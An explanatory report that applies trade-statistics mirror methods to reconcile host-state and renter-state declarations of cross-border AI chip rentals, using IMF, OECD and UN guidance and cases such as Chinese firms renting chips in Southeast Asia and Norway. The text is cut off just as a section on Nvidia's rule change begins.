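# Mirror statistics for reconciling host-declared and renter-declared AI compute

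## Two records of one rental

Mirror statistics are two records of the same flow, one from each partner. In goods trade, for example, customs officers in the exporting country record what left, those in the importing country record what arrived, and a statistician compares the entries to see where they disagree. The same idea could apply to computing power. Companies in one country now rent AI chips (the specialised processors on which developers train and run AI models) located in another, and both governments could declare the same rental. No treaty body or statistical office appears to collect such pairs today. They would become useful if governments agreed to limit, or merely track, how much AI computing each country has, because a rented chip could plausibly count towards both countries' totals.

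### What a rental involves

A company that needs computing power can buy hardware or rent time on someone else's. *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital technology, describes renting as the main option for most organisations outside the leading AI companies, since it spares them the upfront cost.

One rental may involve four or five companies. One owns the building and supplies power and cooling, and another may own the servers. The provider sells computing time on the chips, whether or not it owns them, sometimes to a reseller that rents the time to someone else. The customer sends code and data over the internet and collects the results. The billing entity, which issues the invoice, can be in a country that has neither the chips nor the customer. In Southeast Asia, the company that runs the building is usually not the one computing in it. Garcia Herrero (2026),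 in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, classifies 84% of the region's data centres as colocation sites, where an operator rents out space to others.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a typical case. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, has trained AI systems for finance and science on about 2,300 Blackwell chips, a recent generation from the US designer Nvidia. The chips are in an Indonesian data centre, and INF Tech uses them remotely. Indonesia is therefore the host state, the state where the rented chips are located. China is the renter state if the agreement's rule assigns INF Tech to China.

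Indonesian customs officers could record those chips only when the hardware entered the country. They had nothing to record when the rental began, and would have nothing to record if INF Tech left and a Japanese bank took over the same racks. So a count of rentals needs a unit that measures use over time. A natural one is the chip-hour, which is one chip available to a customer for one hour, converted to a reference chip (here Nvidia's H100) so that fast and slow chips can be added together. If INF Tech had its 2,300 chips round the clock for a year, that would be about 20 million chip-hours before the conversion, and more after it, because a Blackwell chip is faster than an H100.

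### Whose total the chips enter

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing depend on what the estimator counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by ownership and puts Chinese companies at just over 5% of the computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding what they rent offshore. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a figure of about 10% since 2022, based on customs records of where chips ended up. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes chips abroad that Chinese users access remotely and estimates the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of the world total of 20 million, which ChinaTalk takes from Epoch AI.

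Renting explains only part of the spread. For example, ChinaTalk counts smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's ownership figure leaves out. Still, negotiators who wanted a low or a high number for China could each find a respectable source, and an agreement that didn't specify how to count rented compute would invite that argument.

The simplest rule would count every chip in the country where it is located. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, an OECD working paper, also counts by location, but it counts cloud regions (the physical hubs where major providers keep their hardware) rather than individual chips. Inspectors could check a chip count by walking through the building, without learning who the customers are. But if an agreement limited each country's compute, a country at its limit could keep training larger models by renting chips abroad,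 and those chips would count against the host's limit. If the host had not joined the agreement, they would not count against any country's limit.

Renter attribution is the alternative. It is an accounting rule that subtracts rented compute from the host state's total and adds it to the renter state's:

> national compute = compute hosted − compute rented out + compute rented in

All terms are in chip-hours over the same period, and the rentals are only those that cross a border. The rule assigns compute to the user's country, and who uses the compute is presumably what matters for an agreement about AI development. But the rule depends heavily on paperwork, because an inspector can count the chips in a hall but can't tell from the racks which country's customer is using them.

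In an invented example, state A hosts 100 million chip-hours in a year, state B hosts 50 million and state C hosts none. A provider in A rents 20 million chip-hours to a company that belongs to B. Correct records subtract the rental from A's total and add it to B's, which leaves A with 80 million and B with 70 million. The sum is still the 150 million chip-hours that physically exist. The worldwide total is also unchanged by rentals, as long as each one is subtracted once and added once.

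| Who records the rental | A's total | B's total | C's total | Sum | Do the declarations clash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, correctly | 80 | 70 | 0 | 150 | No |
| Only B (double counting) | 100 | 70 | 0 | 170 | Yes |
| Only A (omission) | 80 | 50 | 0 | 130 | Yes |
| A and C, both naming C as renter (wrong attribution) | 80 | 50 | 20 | 150 | No |
| Nobody (wrong attribution) | 100 | 50 | 0 | 150 | No |

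Double counting occurs when the renter state adds the chip-hours to its national total but the host state fails to subtract them from its own. Omission occurs when the host state subtracts them but the renter state does not add them, so 20 million chip-hours are missing from the world total. Wrong attribution assigns the chip-hours to a state other than the renter. That state may be a third country, or the host itself if neither government recorded the rental. The world total is still correct, which makes the error harder to notice.

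A declaration can name the wrong country even when no government acts in bad faith. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* describes a Chinese AI company that trained models in a Malaysian data centre under a rental agreement signed by its Singapore-registered subsidiary. When Singapore tightened its controls, the Malaysian operator asked the client to register in Malaysia. Although the same people did the training throughout, an official working from the contracts would have declared a rental to Singapore at first and nothing after the change, because a Malaysian company would then be renting chips in Malaysia.

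Invoices can be just as misleading. According to 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 Chinese report on the risks of using Southeast Asian computing power, customers with a billing address in Singapore account for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but more than 99% of the chips billed there go elsewhere. Although these are chip sales rather than rentals, a rental record that treated the billing address as the customer's home would have the same flaw.

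### What a second declaration adds

An outsider who has only A's declaration can check whether its figures are consistent with each other and with the number of chips in A's data centres. Neither check reveals much about who the customers were. B's declaration supplies a second figure for the same quantity, ideally from different paperwork. The difference between the two figures (the discrepancy) belongs to one pair of states and one period, which narrows the search a good deal.

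The method has already found a discrepancy in AI hardware, though in shipments rather than rentals. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of matching exports. Neither figure would have looked unusual alone. Trade partners' records also diverge for innocent reasons, so the $3.2 billion gap is a lead but not proof of smuggling, and the title's "consistent with" is about the right strength.

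For compute, incentives provide a further argument for paired declarations, though nobody has yet had the chance to test it. Suppose an agreement caps national totals and uses renter attribution. The host state then gains from declaring a rental, because that lowers its own total, while the renter state would rather leave it out. Two governments that want opposite errors check each other better than two that want the same one. If only the renter state declared rentals, it could conceal one by filing a false form, whereas under paired declarations the host would also have to omit it.

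The table's last column shows where the comparison fails. If A and C both take the Singapore-style subsidiary at face value, their entries agree and both are wrong. If B had declared the rental while A named C, the entries would have conflicted and raised the question of who the customer was. If nobody declares anything, there is nothing to compare. Agreement between two declarations is also weaker evidence when both rely on the same provider's invoice, since the second figure is then only a copy of the first.

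### How much computing crosses borders

Chinese companies do rent AI chips abroad, and some of the rentals are large. Tan reported in May 2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's biggest technology companies, had been training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Tencent, another of the biggest, had agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. 华尔街见闻 recounts that on 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, said the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had trained on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand, though this is an accusation by a government with an interest in the matter. In November AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cited three people familiar with the matter who said Chinese companies were trying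 to rent more capacity abroad before Washington could tighten its rules.

Washington tightened them that month by requiring data centres anywhere to hold a US licence before serving companies headquartered in China. By 1 December Nvidia had told local partners that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool* (2026). Any figure for the size of this market may therefore soon be out of date.

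The figures were already weak because, as Garcia Herrero notes, no public data show how much Southeast Asian capacity serves Chinese firms. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, or 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. Even the lower estimate is only a rough measure of rentals, because it counts Chinese-owned data centres as well as Chinese tenants, and a Chinese owner can have customers from anywhere.

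The Institute for Progress, a US think tank cited by Garcia Herrero, gives an estimate closer to the accounting identity. It puts computing power rented abroad at 23% of China's total in 2026 and possibly 32% in 2027. If those shares are right, and ignoring anything China rents out, counting compute by renter instead of by location would raise China's total by about 30% in 2026 and 47% in 2027. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) treats the true amount as unknown but calculates that even a modest share of US cloud computing could be adding more than 60% to what China has. The two estimates use different baselines, so they don't directly contradict each other. Even a 30% adjustment to a major power's total is too large for an agreement to leave to guesswork.

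The guesswork is partly because nobody has to report. The World Bank chapter cites companies that guard details of their infrastructure, governments that treat the subject as a matter of national security, and the lack of any standard framework for reporting across countries. Paired declarations would need such a framework to be comparable.

### Declarations in proposals for AI agreements

Researchers who study how states could verify an AI agreement use declarations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a system in which a state reports where its AI chips are, inspectors visit the data centres to count them, and security cameras help ensure that the declared chips are not moved. For an agreement that bans very large training runs, they add what they call compute accounting. Each data centre keeps a registry of what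 its chips have done, verifiers check the registry, and the data centre must show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job differently. Verifiers would check that the declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules, and separately that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. The declarations are self-reported, and verifiers would check them mostly with technical devices on or near the chips, along with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. The paper's threshold for large-scale use is thousands of chips over several months, so a rental like INF Tech's would fall near the bottom of the range.

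Both schemes check a declaration against physical or human evidence about the same chips. Going by their summaries, neither requires the host state and the renter state each to declare a rental so that someone can compare the two. This may matter little for the schemes' own purposes, since a forbidden training run is forbidden whoever pays for it. But it matters for national totals, which depend on the renter's country. A registry could account for every chip-hour in a Malaysian data centre, describe each job correctly, and still list a Singapore subsidiary as the customer.

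## Why trade partners' records of the same flow disagree

Judging by trade in goods, two governments that declared the same rental in good faith would probably still report different figures. In 2016 Canada recorded $48.6 billion of imports from China, while China recorded $27.3 billion of exports to Canada. The UN Statistics Division's *IMTS Bilateral asymmetries* (2019), a guide that teaches officials how to explain such gaps, uses figures from Statistics Canada to account for all but $0.5 billion of the $21.3 billion difference, without finding any dishonesty. An analyst would need to know how large a gap honest reporting is likely to produce before drawing conclusions from a discrepancy between compute declarations.

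### How the IMF uses a partner's record

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has one of the longest runs of mirror data in its Direction of Trade Statistics, first published in 1950, which lists each country's exports and imports of goods by partner. Marini, Dippelsman and Stanger (2018) explain how IMF staff compile it in *New Estimates for Direction of Trade Statistics*. The monthly update relies on data from about 100 countries, which account for more than 90% of world trade. Staff take EU countries' figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and use annual figures from a UN database for countries that don't report to the IMF. They publish official figures as they receive them, so if Canada's figure conflicts with China's, both go into the dataset without being reconciled.

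Staff use a partner's record when a government has sent nothing. They treat a month as missing only if the country has previously reported trade with that partner and has sent no breakdown by partner for that month. If it reported trade with other partners but not this one, they assume the trade was zero.

Until 2017 staff filled a gap by taking the partner's figure and adjusting it by 10% for freight and insurance. The adjustment was necessary because exporters value goods as they leave the port, while most importers add the cost of getting them to the border. An import figure should therefore be somewhat higher than the matching export figure. Since an upgrade in March 2017, staff have used only the change in the partner's figure:

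> estimate for this month = the country's own figure for last month × (partner's figure this month ÷ partner's figure last month)

Suppose a country last reported exports of $80 million, in a month when its partner recorded $110 million of imports. The country then misses a month, and the partner's figure rises to $121 million. The old method would estimate exports at 121 ÷ 1.10, or $110 million, which would look like a jump of more than a third. The new method gives $88 million, because it keeps the existing disagreement between the two countries' figures and so doesn't mistake it for a sudden change in trade.

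If the partner has no figure either, staff use the change in the country's total trade or, if that is unavailable, the change in the trade its other partners report. They then adjust the monthly estimates so they add up to any quarterly or annual figures the government has published. Staff now apply the freight adjustment only to countries that have never reported trade by partner, dividing the partner's imports by 1.06 to estimate exports and multiplying the partner's exports by 1.06 to estimate imports. The 6% is an average from an OECD database of transport and insurance costs. Twenty of the 210 countries in the dataset depend entirely on their partners' figures.

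A compute agreement couldn't simply copy this approach. IMF staff want a complete dataset, but a verifier needs to compare the two sides' records, and a figure derived from the partner's record can't be used to check that record. The problem would be larger for services. According to an IMF breakdown, about 35% of the values in a newer research dataset on bilateral services trade come from the partner's side. A register of compute declarations would have to mark any such estimate and exclude it from the matching. The rule on zeros would also have to change. If a renter state lists rentals from five host states and leaves out a sixth, it might have rented nothing there or might not have checked, so a verifier would want the government to write down the zero.

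### Causes that need no dishonesty

Freight and insurance are the textbook cause of a discrepancy. The IMF's *Asymmetries Arising from the CIF/FOB Adjustments in Recording International Trade in BPM6* (2019) describes inconsistent guidance between the national and international accounts, which adds some confusion, and considers invoice values as a possible remedy. The effect of freight and insurance is modest next to the gap between Canada and China, and it can also be hidden in the totals. World imports should exceed world exports by roughly the cost of transport, but Marini and colleagues found an excess of only about 1.5% in 2015, against the 6% that the OECD's data would suggest. They attribute the mismatch to other differences between the records, such as timing and exchange rates. World totals can therefore nearly agree even when the records of individual pairs of countries differ widely.

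Compute has no freight costs, and counting in chip-hours avoids most other pricing problems because discounts and exchange-rate changes affect the invoice but not the hours. Declarations can still differ if governments convert to a reference chip at different rates. If Indonesia counted each of INF Tech's Blackwell chips as two H100s and China counted each as two and a half (both factors are invented), they would declare about 40 million and 50 million chip-hours a year for identical use. Trade statisticians cannot fully eliminate discrepancies caused by freight, but negotiators could eliminate this one by agreeing on a single conversion table.

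Trade partners can record the same goods in different years when the goods leave in December and arrive in January. In the Canadian case, this explained only $234 million, about 0.5% of Canada's recorded imports from China, even though much of the trade goes by sea. Goods can also sit in a customs warehouse for months before the importing country counts them. Compute rentals have no shipping delay, because the customer has the chips as soon as the provider supplies them, but the paperwork can still lag. A provider might report from its meters every month while the customer's accountants wait for an invoice or spread a prepayment over the year. Such delays would mostly cancel out in a steady market, but if the market doubled every year, a renter state that always booked rentals one month late would report about 6% less than the host state each year.

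Customs declarations sometimes put goods under the wrong product code, so the two governments record the same shipment under different headings. Records of compute can disagree in a similar way if the two states differ on what counts as a rental. One provider may offer bare chips, another a managed service that trains a model on the customer's data, and a third only answers from a finished model that runs on its chips. If the host state declares all three and the renter state declares only the first, the difference in definitions could produce a very large discrepancy.

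Countries also differ in the smallest transaction they record. A compute agreement would presumably have a reporting threshold, below which nobody would have to declare a rental. Even a common threshold can produce a gap if, for example, one government applies it to each contract and the other to each company. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 chips and a provider rents 1,200 to a corporate group under one contract. The group divides them equally among three subsidiaries, each of which files its own return. Everyone follows the rule as they understand it, but the host state declares 1,200 chips, while the renter state counts three rentals of 400 and declares nothing.

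Confidentiality can keep a flow out of one country's records while it still appears in the other's. Marini and colleagues note that some countries leave out their trade with particular partners to keep it confidential. This problem may be worse for compute because there are so few large customers. If Tencent's deal for 15,000 chips were the only big rental from Japan to China, publishing a total for the two countries would come close to publishing the contract. Governments could exchange such figures privately, but a customer that works for a defence ministry might not appear in either country's declaration.

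UNSD also lists differences in how countries define their territory. Some count goods as soon as they enter the country, while others wait until the goods leave a free zone or bonded warehouse. A data centre in a special economic zone could raise the same question. Stating in advance that the host state's territory includes its zones would easily settle it.

### Goods that pass through Hong Kong

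Most of the gap between Canada's and China's records arose because the two governments named different partners for the same goods. None of the causes above comes close to explaining it. Under international guidelines, the importing country should record where goods originated, and the exporting country should record their last known destination. Each rule is sensible, but the resulting records conflict when goods stop in a third country on the way.

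Trade between China and the United States through Hong Kong is the standard case. In an invented example, a Chinese factory sells phones for $80 million to a trading company in Hong Kong, which sells them on to an American buyer for $100 million. The factory's customs declaration gives Hong Kong as the destination. American customs officers see that the phones were made in China and record China as the partner. Leaving out freight, the records look like this:

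| Flow ($ million) | Exporter's record | Importer's record | Exporter minus importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| China to Hong Kong | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Hong Kong to United States | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| China to United States | 0 | 100 | −100 |

Statisticians comparing only Chinese and American figures would find $100 million of imports with no matching export. If Chinese customs had known that the phones were bound for the United States, that gap would shrink to the trader's $20 million margin. But Hong Kong would then have $80 million of imports from China with no matching export.

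Hong Kong causes so much of this disagreement because about 90% of its exports, according to the OECD, are re-exports, meaning goods that a country imports and sends out again without significant processing. Most of these goods come from mainland China, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The United States is among the main destinations.

The choice of which country to record as the partner also has political consequences. UNSD notes that if the United States recorded these goods by the country that consigned them, its trade balance with China would look much better and its balance with Hong Kong much worse. Published estimates of China's AI computing differ partly because of a similar choice.

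The Canadian figures show how far an adjustment for third countries can go. Statisticians removed from the importer's record any goods that had arrived through a third country, and from the exporter's record any re-exports of foreign goods. They then corrected for timing and freight where necessary.

| 2016, $ billion | China to Canada | Canada to China |
|---|---|---|
| Importer's record | 48.6 | 18.3 |
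| Exporter's record | 27.3 | 15.8 |
| Importer minus exporter, as published | 21.3 | 2.5 |
| Arrived through third countries (off the importer's record) | 20.7 | 3.5 |
| Freight and insurance (off the importer's record) | none | 1.2 |
| Timing (off the importer's record) | 0.2 | none |
| Re-exports (off the exporter's record) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Importer minus exporter, after adjustment | 0.5 | −1.6 |

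The first column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding. About 81% of the indirect trade reached Canada through the United States and 12.5% through Hong Kong. In the other direction, the published gap was only $2.5 billion, but the corrections came to $5.3 billion and left a gap of $1.6 billion with the opposite sign. A small discrepancy can therefore be the net result of much larger ones that offset each other.

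Records for individual products are harder to reconcile than the totals. Canada recorded $548 million of light vehicle exports to China, while China recorded $6 million of imports. Excluding $544 million of re-exported foreign vehicles nearly closes that gap. Adjusting for third countries leaves about a third of the gap for mobile phones, but nearly doubles the gap for video game consoles, from $304 million to $590 million. China also recorded $213 million of durum wheat imports from Canada in a year when Canada recorded no such exports. UNSD does not explain that discrepancy and advises statisticians to check the original customs declarations and, if necessary, contact the companies.

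A compute reseller could play the same role as Hong Kong in the table. Suppose a provider in Malaysia rents chips to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them on to a company in Shanghai. Malaysia records a rental to Singapore, where its last known customer is. China records a rental from Malaysia, where the chips are. Singapore records one rental from Malaysia and another to China. China therefore reports a rental from Malaysia that Malaysia doesn't report as going to China, while Singapore reports a rental to China that China doesn't report as coming from Singapore. The two gaps are equal in size and opposite in direction. Statisticians at the OECD already look for such offsetting gaps when they infer unreported trade through hubs like Singapore and the Netherlands. The gaps should be easier to find in chip-hours than in dollars, because a reseller can mark up the price but can't increase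 the number of chip-hours.

Records would be easier to reconcile if everyone reported the intermediary, but few countries do so for goods. The OECD finds that only about 30% report the value and destination of their re-exports, and about 20% also report the origin. In 2024, US and Mexican records of their trade with each other differed by about $10.2 billion in semiconductors alone. The United States had counted foreign-made chips that it sent on to Mexico, while Mexico attributed them to the countries that made them. UNSD's guide recommends that importers also record the country that consigned the goods, but warns that customs paperwork may be a poor source for it. A compute agreement would have the advantage of starting with a new form, so both governments could be asked to report the reseller as well as the customer and the location of the chips.

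### Why services are the closer model

Compute rentals are services, like legal advice or insurance, so they do not pass through customs as a container of phones does. Marini and colleagues explain that the IMF left services out of its Direction of Trade Statistics because the dataset relies on customs declarations, and services have no equivalent source.

The missing source matters more as services trade grows. Services made up about a quarter of world trade in 2023, and the OECD's *Monitoring global services trade* (2025) estimates that suppliers could deliver about 55% of them over a computer network. The same article attributes severe data gaps and large discrepancies between partners to the intangibility of services.

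To measure trade in services, statistical offices have to survey companies or collect reports from banks on payments. Many never find out which country the trade was with. Liberatore and Wettstein (2021), in *The OECD-WTO Balanced Trade in Services Database (BaTIS)*, count only around 65 economies that report any of their services trade by partner. In their updated figures for 2021, the partner is known for 65% of the world's services exports by value and 61% of imports. For goods, official figures by partner covered about 98% of world trade in 2015.

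The shares are below average for telecommunications, computer and information services, the category that includes computing, at 50% of exports and 59% of imports in 2021. Coverage also varies by region. A World Trade Organization announcement from January 2021, which 3News reposted, put it at more than 90% of services trade for Europe but 36% for Asia, with no African or Middle Eastern economy reporting by partner at that time. Many of the rentals in the previous section took place in Asia, so some of the governments whose declarations would matter most may have little practice in recording services by partner.

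Trade partners' records can disagree even when both have good statistical offices. The United Kingdom and the United States have each reported a surplus in services trade with the other, which can't be true of both. *Bilateral Trade in Services* (Li, Meleshchuk and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by the UK's Office for National Statistics of the records for 2016 to 2018. The UK's figure for its exports to the United States was £23.5 billion higher than the American figure for the same flow, and its figure for imports from the United States was £19.9 billion lower than the American one.

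Each government recorded more sales than its partner recorded purchases. The two gaps total £43.4 billion, as do the two reported balances, which should sum to zero. The direction of the trade balance depends on whose records one uses, and there is no intermediary like Hong Kong to explain the difference.

Li and colleagues list the usual reasons for discrepancies in services: different ways of collecting data, different reporting standards and classifications, and the complex structure of multinational companies. The last seems especially troublesome for compute. When a British subsidiary of an American bank buys a service from a third affiliate, the accountants in each country may reasonably disagree about who sold what to whom. An AI developer with a parent in one country, a research office in another and a contract signed in a third would present the same difficulty, even if nobody were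 hiding anything.

Unlike most services, compute can be measured as a physical quantity. There is no independent count of how much legal advice crossed the Atlantic, but a verifier can calculate the most chip-hours a data centre could have supplied in a year by multiplying its number of chips by the hours in the year. The US–UK gap therefore probably overstates how much two governments would disagree about the amount of compute, though it may be about right for how much they would disagree about whose compute it was. Both of these claims are inferences.

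### Which record to believe

Economists who need a single figure usually choose one partner's record. For goods, they tend to trust the importer's, because customs officers have a reason to check imports closely when collecting duties. For services, Li and colleagues prefer the exporter's, because statistical agencies and central banks typically gather data on services exports through compulsory surveys, and services imports leave no customs record to check. This preference is only a rule of thumb, and they expect a country's import data to be about as good as its export data if it compiles its figures from bank payments.

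World totals lend some support to exporters' figures. The current accounts of all countries, which combine trade with cross-border income, should sum to zero. *Large Current Account Discrepancies are Persistent at the Global Level* (Gavrilovic, Gweder and colleagues, 2025) reports that they summed to almost $500 billion in 2024, mainly because of services. A positive sum in services means that sellers recorded more than buyers did. A plausible reason is that surveys more reliably reach the relatively few companies that export services than the many that buy them. Compute is probably similar, with a limited number of providers that meter their chips and a much larger number of customers who may never have filled in a statistical form.

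Under a cap with renter attribution, a dishonest renter state would declare less than the host state. An honest renter state might well do the same because buyers are harder to survey. The direction of a discrepancy would therefore be little evidence of concealment.

The IMF set up a Task Team on Global Asymmetries to find out why such gaps persist and how to reduce them. *Findings of the Task Team on Global Asymmetries* (Howell, 2025) lists four broad sources: gaps in coverage, departures from the international standards, different estimation methods and source data, and different rules for attributing a transaction to a partner country. It also identifies multinational companies as a particular problem, because their production arrangements and holding companies are hard to record in national accounts. The team provisionally advised countries to compare their records in joint studies, share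 data, harmonise definitions and improve their surveys.

These are sensible proposals, but most of them ask governments to do more of what they have done for years. Gavrilovic and colleagues report that the discrepancy in services has increased substantially over the past two decades, so negotiators of a new compute regime shouldn't expect practice alone to close the gaps. The regime could do better on definitions and attribution, which negotiators can settle before the first declaration, than on coverage, which depends on what each government can find out from its own companies.

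The political economists Lukas Linsi, Brian Burgoon and Daniel Mügge argue against choosing either partner's record, because neither is reliably better. Several of the cases above support them. An economist who trusted importers on durum wheat would accept $213 million of trade that the exporter has no record of. World exports of ships exceed world imports, and UNSD thinks this may be because importers under-report. The OECD and the World Trade Organization avoid the choice by publishing a weighted average of the two records. For the United States and the United Kingdom, OECD (2018) shows the balanced figure falling between the two countries' own. The average is useful to an economist who needs one number, but it is wrong if either government's figure was correct.

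The objection seems to hold for goods and services as a whole, but one record may still be better on a particular point. For a compute rental, the provider's meters are probably the best evidence of how many hours the customer had. The renter state is better placed to find out who the customer is, at least if the company is registered there. A rule that one government's declaration always prevails would discard the better evidence on one of those points.

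## Deciding which state is the host and which is the renter

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has rented 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway from Nscale, a British provider, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026). Nscale's formal customer is Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026).

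Norwegian officials could declare this contract as a rental of about 20 million chip-hours a year from Norway to Singapore, since the chips are in Norway and a Singapore company signed it. Chinese officials could declare the same chip-hours as a rental from the United Kingdom to China, since a Chinese group is paying a British provider. Both declarations are accurate, but they have no country in common, so a statistician could not match them. Negotiators would have to agree on which facts determine the host and renter states before officials filed any declarations.

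### Six candidate rules

An agreement could pair any of three definitions of the host state with any of three definitions of the renter state, which gives nine possible pairs. The host could be the state where the chips are located, where the provider is resident, or where the billing entity issues the invoice. The renter could be the state where the customer that signs the contract is resident, where that customer's ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) has its headquarters, or where the people using the chips work.

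An inspector can see where the chips are, but not where the provider is resident. Residence still suits trade statistics, because they record transactions between residents of different economies. A subsidiary counts as a resident of the country where it operates, even if a foreign parent owns all of it. The country an invoice comes from is the easiest fact to find in a company's accounts and also the easiest to change, because a large group can bill from almost any country where it has an office.

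Identifying the customer from the contract has the advantage that both parties hold a copy. Ownership can be hard to trace. Nscale's filing for its planned US stock-market listing doesn't name ByteDance, even though ByteDance reportedly brought in nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales. Officials would probably find it hard to divide chip-hours by the user's location, though that is perhaps closest to what people ordinarily mean by using a computer. A team may work in several countries, an engineer can log in while travelling, and a training run can continue for weeks with nobody at a keyboard.

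### How balance-of-payments statisticians treat the cloud

Statisticians who compile the balance of payments, a country's record of its transactions with the rest of the world, face a similar choice when companies buy cloud computing abroad. The IMF's *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*, a consultation draft, explains how to make it. IMF staff wrote the draft with contributors from Eurostat, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bank of Japan. It deals with money rather than chip-hours, but it covers the same kinds of companies and contracts.

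The guidance covers metered computing that customers access on demand over a network. A fixed-term contract, such as an annual one, is not on demand, so some large AI rentals may fall outside the definition. Under the 2025 balance-of-payments manual, a customer that has a long contract for a dedicated server and bears the operating risk counts as the server's owner.

In principle, statisticians should record the service as coming from the country where the provider supplies it. This is simple when a user in country A pays 100 to a company in country B that runs its own machines there, because A then imports 100 of computer services from B. It is also simple when the user in A pays a local subsidiary that runs a data centre in A, because no service crosses a border. The only international entry is any dividend the subsidiary pays its foreign parent.

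The difficulty begins with the guidance's Case 3, in which a user in A pays 100 to a cloud company's headquarters in C. The computing takes place in a subsidiary's data centre in B, and the headquarters sends the subsidiary 60 to cover its operating costs. Case 3A adds a billing centre in D, which collects the 100 from the user and passes it on to the headquarters. The guidance gives a "first-best" and a "second-best" way to record these transactions.

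| Country | First-best (both cases) | Second-best, Case 3 | Second-best, Case 3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (user) | Imports 100 from B | Imports 100 from C | Imports 100 from D |
| B (data centre) | Exports 100 to A, pays dividends of 40 to C | Exports 60 to C | Exports 60 to C |
| C (headquarters) | Receives dividends of 40 from B | Exports 100 to A, imports 60 from B | Exports 100 to D, imports 60 from B |
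| D (billing centre) | Nothing | Not involved | Exports 100 to A, imports 100 from C |
| Total services exports | 100 | 160 | 260 |

The first-best method treats the user as if it had paid the data centre directly. Since the subsidiary in B received only 60, statisticians record the other 40 as profit paid to its parent as a dividend, though nobody formally declared one. The second-best method follows the payments. Each country's overall balance is the same under both methods (A is down 100, B is up 60 and C is up 40), but the partners and gross totals are very different. In Case 3A, 100 worth of computing produces 260 of recorded exports.

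In practice, the guidance favours the method called second-best, partly because there is little evidence of where the computing takes place. The IMF's *Measurement of Cloud Computing in National Accounts* (2023) explains that cloud providers pool their machines and shift work between sites automatically, so a customer can't tell which machines are doing the work. According to the later guidance, even providers can't always determine the location easily.

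The other reason is consistency. Suppose statisticians in A use the first-best method while those in B and C follow the payments. A then records 100 of imports from B, which B doesn't report as exports to A, and C records 100 of exports to A, which A doesn't report as imports from C. Mixing the methods produces two discrepancies, each as large as the whole transaction, even though nobody has made a mistake. If everyone follows the payments, every pair of records agrees.

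That agreement would be of very little use in a register of compute, because none of the second-best entries shows a user in A running work on chips in B. C appears as a large supplier although it may have no data centres, and in Case 3A the user's apparent supplier is D, which only issues invoices. The guidance cites Luxembourg as an example of a country that hosts several such billing centres.

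Payments also distort the quantity of compute. If the user paid 100 for 50 million chip-hours, B supplied all of them, but someone who converted B's 60 of exports at the user's price would infer only 30 million. The accounts place the other 40, which is profit and overheads, in another country.

Eurostat describes the same distortion within the EU. A cloud company can have its legal headquarters in one member state and its data centres in others, so statisticians who rely on payments may record the headquarters' country as the main supplier. They may also record an import when the data centre that did the work is in their own country. Eurostat can't yet say how large the effect is. About half of the member states answered its September 2025 survey on the subject, and they reported serious difficulty collecting data on most cross-border cloud computing.

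The guidance's reasons for following payments are much weaker for the rentals an AI agreement would cover. Providers don't move 500 racks of chips between countries overnight to balance load, and a customer spending hundreds of millions of dollars presumably knows which country its cluster is in. Reporting thresholds would exclude most of the small customers whose work moves around a shared pool. This inference applies to large dedicated clusters, and it would fail if a provider spread one customer's training over several countries.

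### Software that runs on somebody else's chips

A customer may buy finished software, or a platform for building its own, without knowing who owns the machines it runs on. The seller often rents computing from a larger cloud provider under a contract the customer doesn't see. Under the IMF guidance, statisticians should therefore record the seller as the customer's trading partner, wherever the machines are. IMF staff say they may revisit this rule as the industry changes.

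In the guidance's example, a user in A buys software from a company in B but chooses a data centre in A. Statisticians record this as an import from B. If the company in B rents that data centre's chips from their operator, then under an agreement that counts chips, A would be the host state and B the renter state, because the company is using chips on A's territory to make its product. The trade statistics would show services going from B to A, even though computing power was going the other way.

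A compute register could resolve this by treating the software company as the last customer. If an American developer rents chips in Malaysia and sells a chatbot to people in Japan, the developer is the renter, and the Japanese users have bought answers rather than chip-hours. As in the IMF's approach, officials would not have to trace a software purchase back to the machines that run it. The rule would also address differences in how governments define a rental, provided that the agreement says where renting chips ends and selling software begins.

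That boundary may cause more trouble than expected, because a question that seems obvious to a statistician may be unclear to the accounts department answering it. When the US Bureau of Economic Analysis asked multinational companies about their cloud computing sales, some that sold no cloud services reported revenue anyway, because they had moved their own systems to the cloud.

### What happened when Nvidia changed its rule

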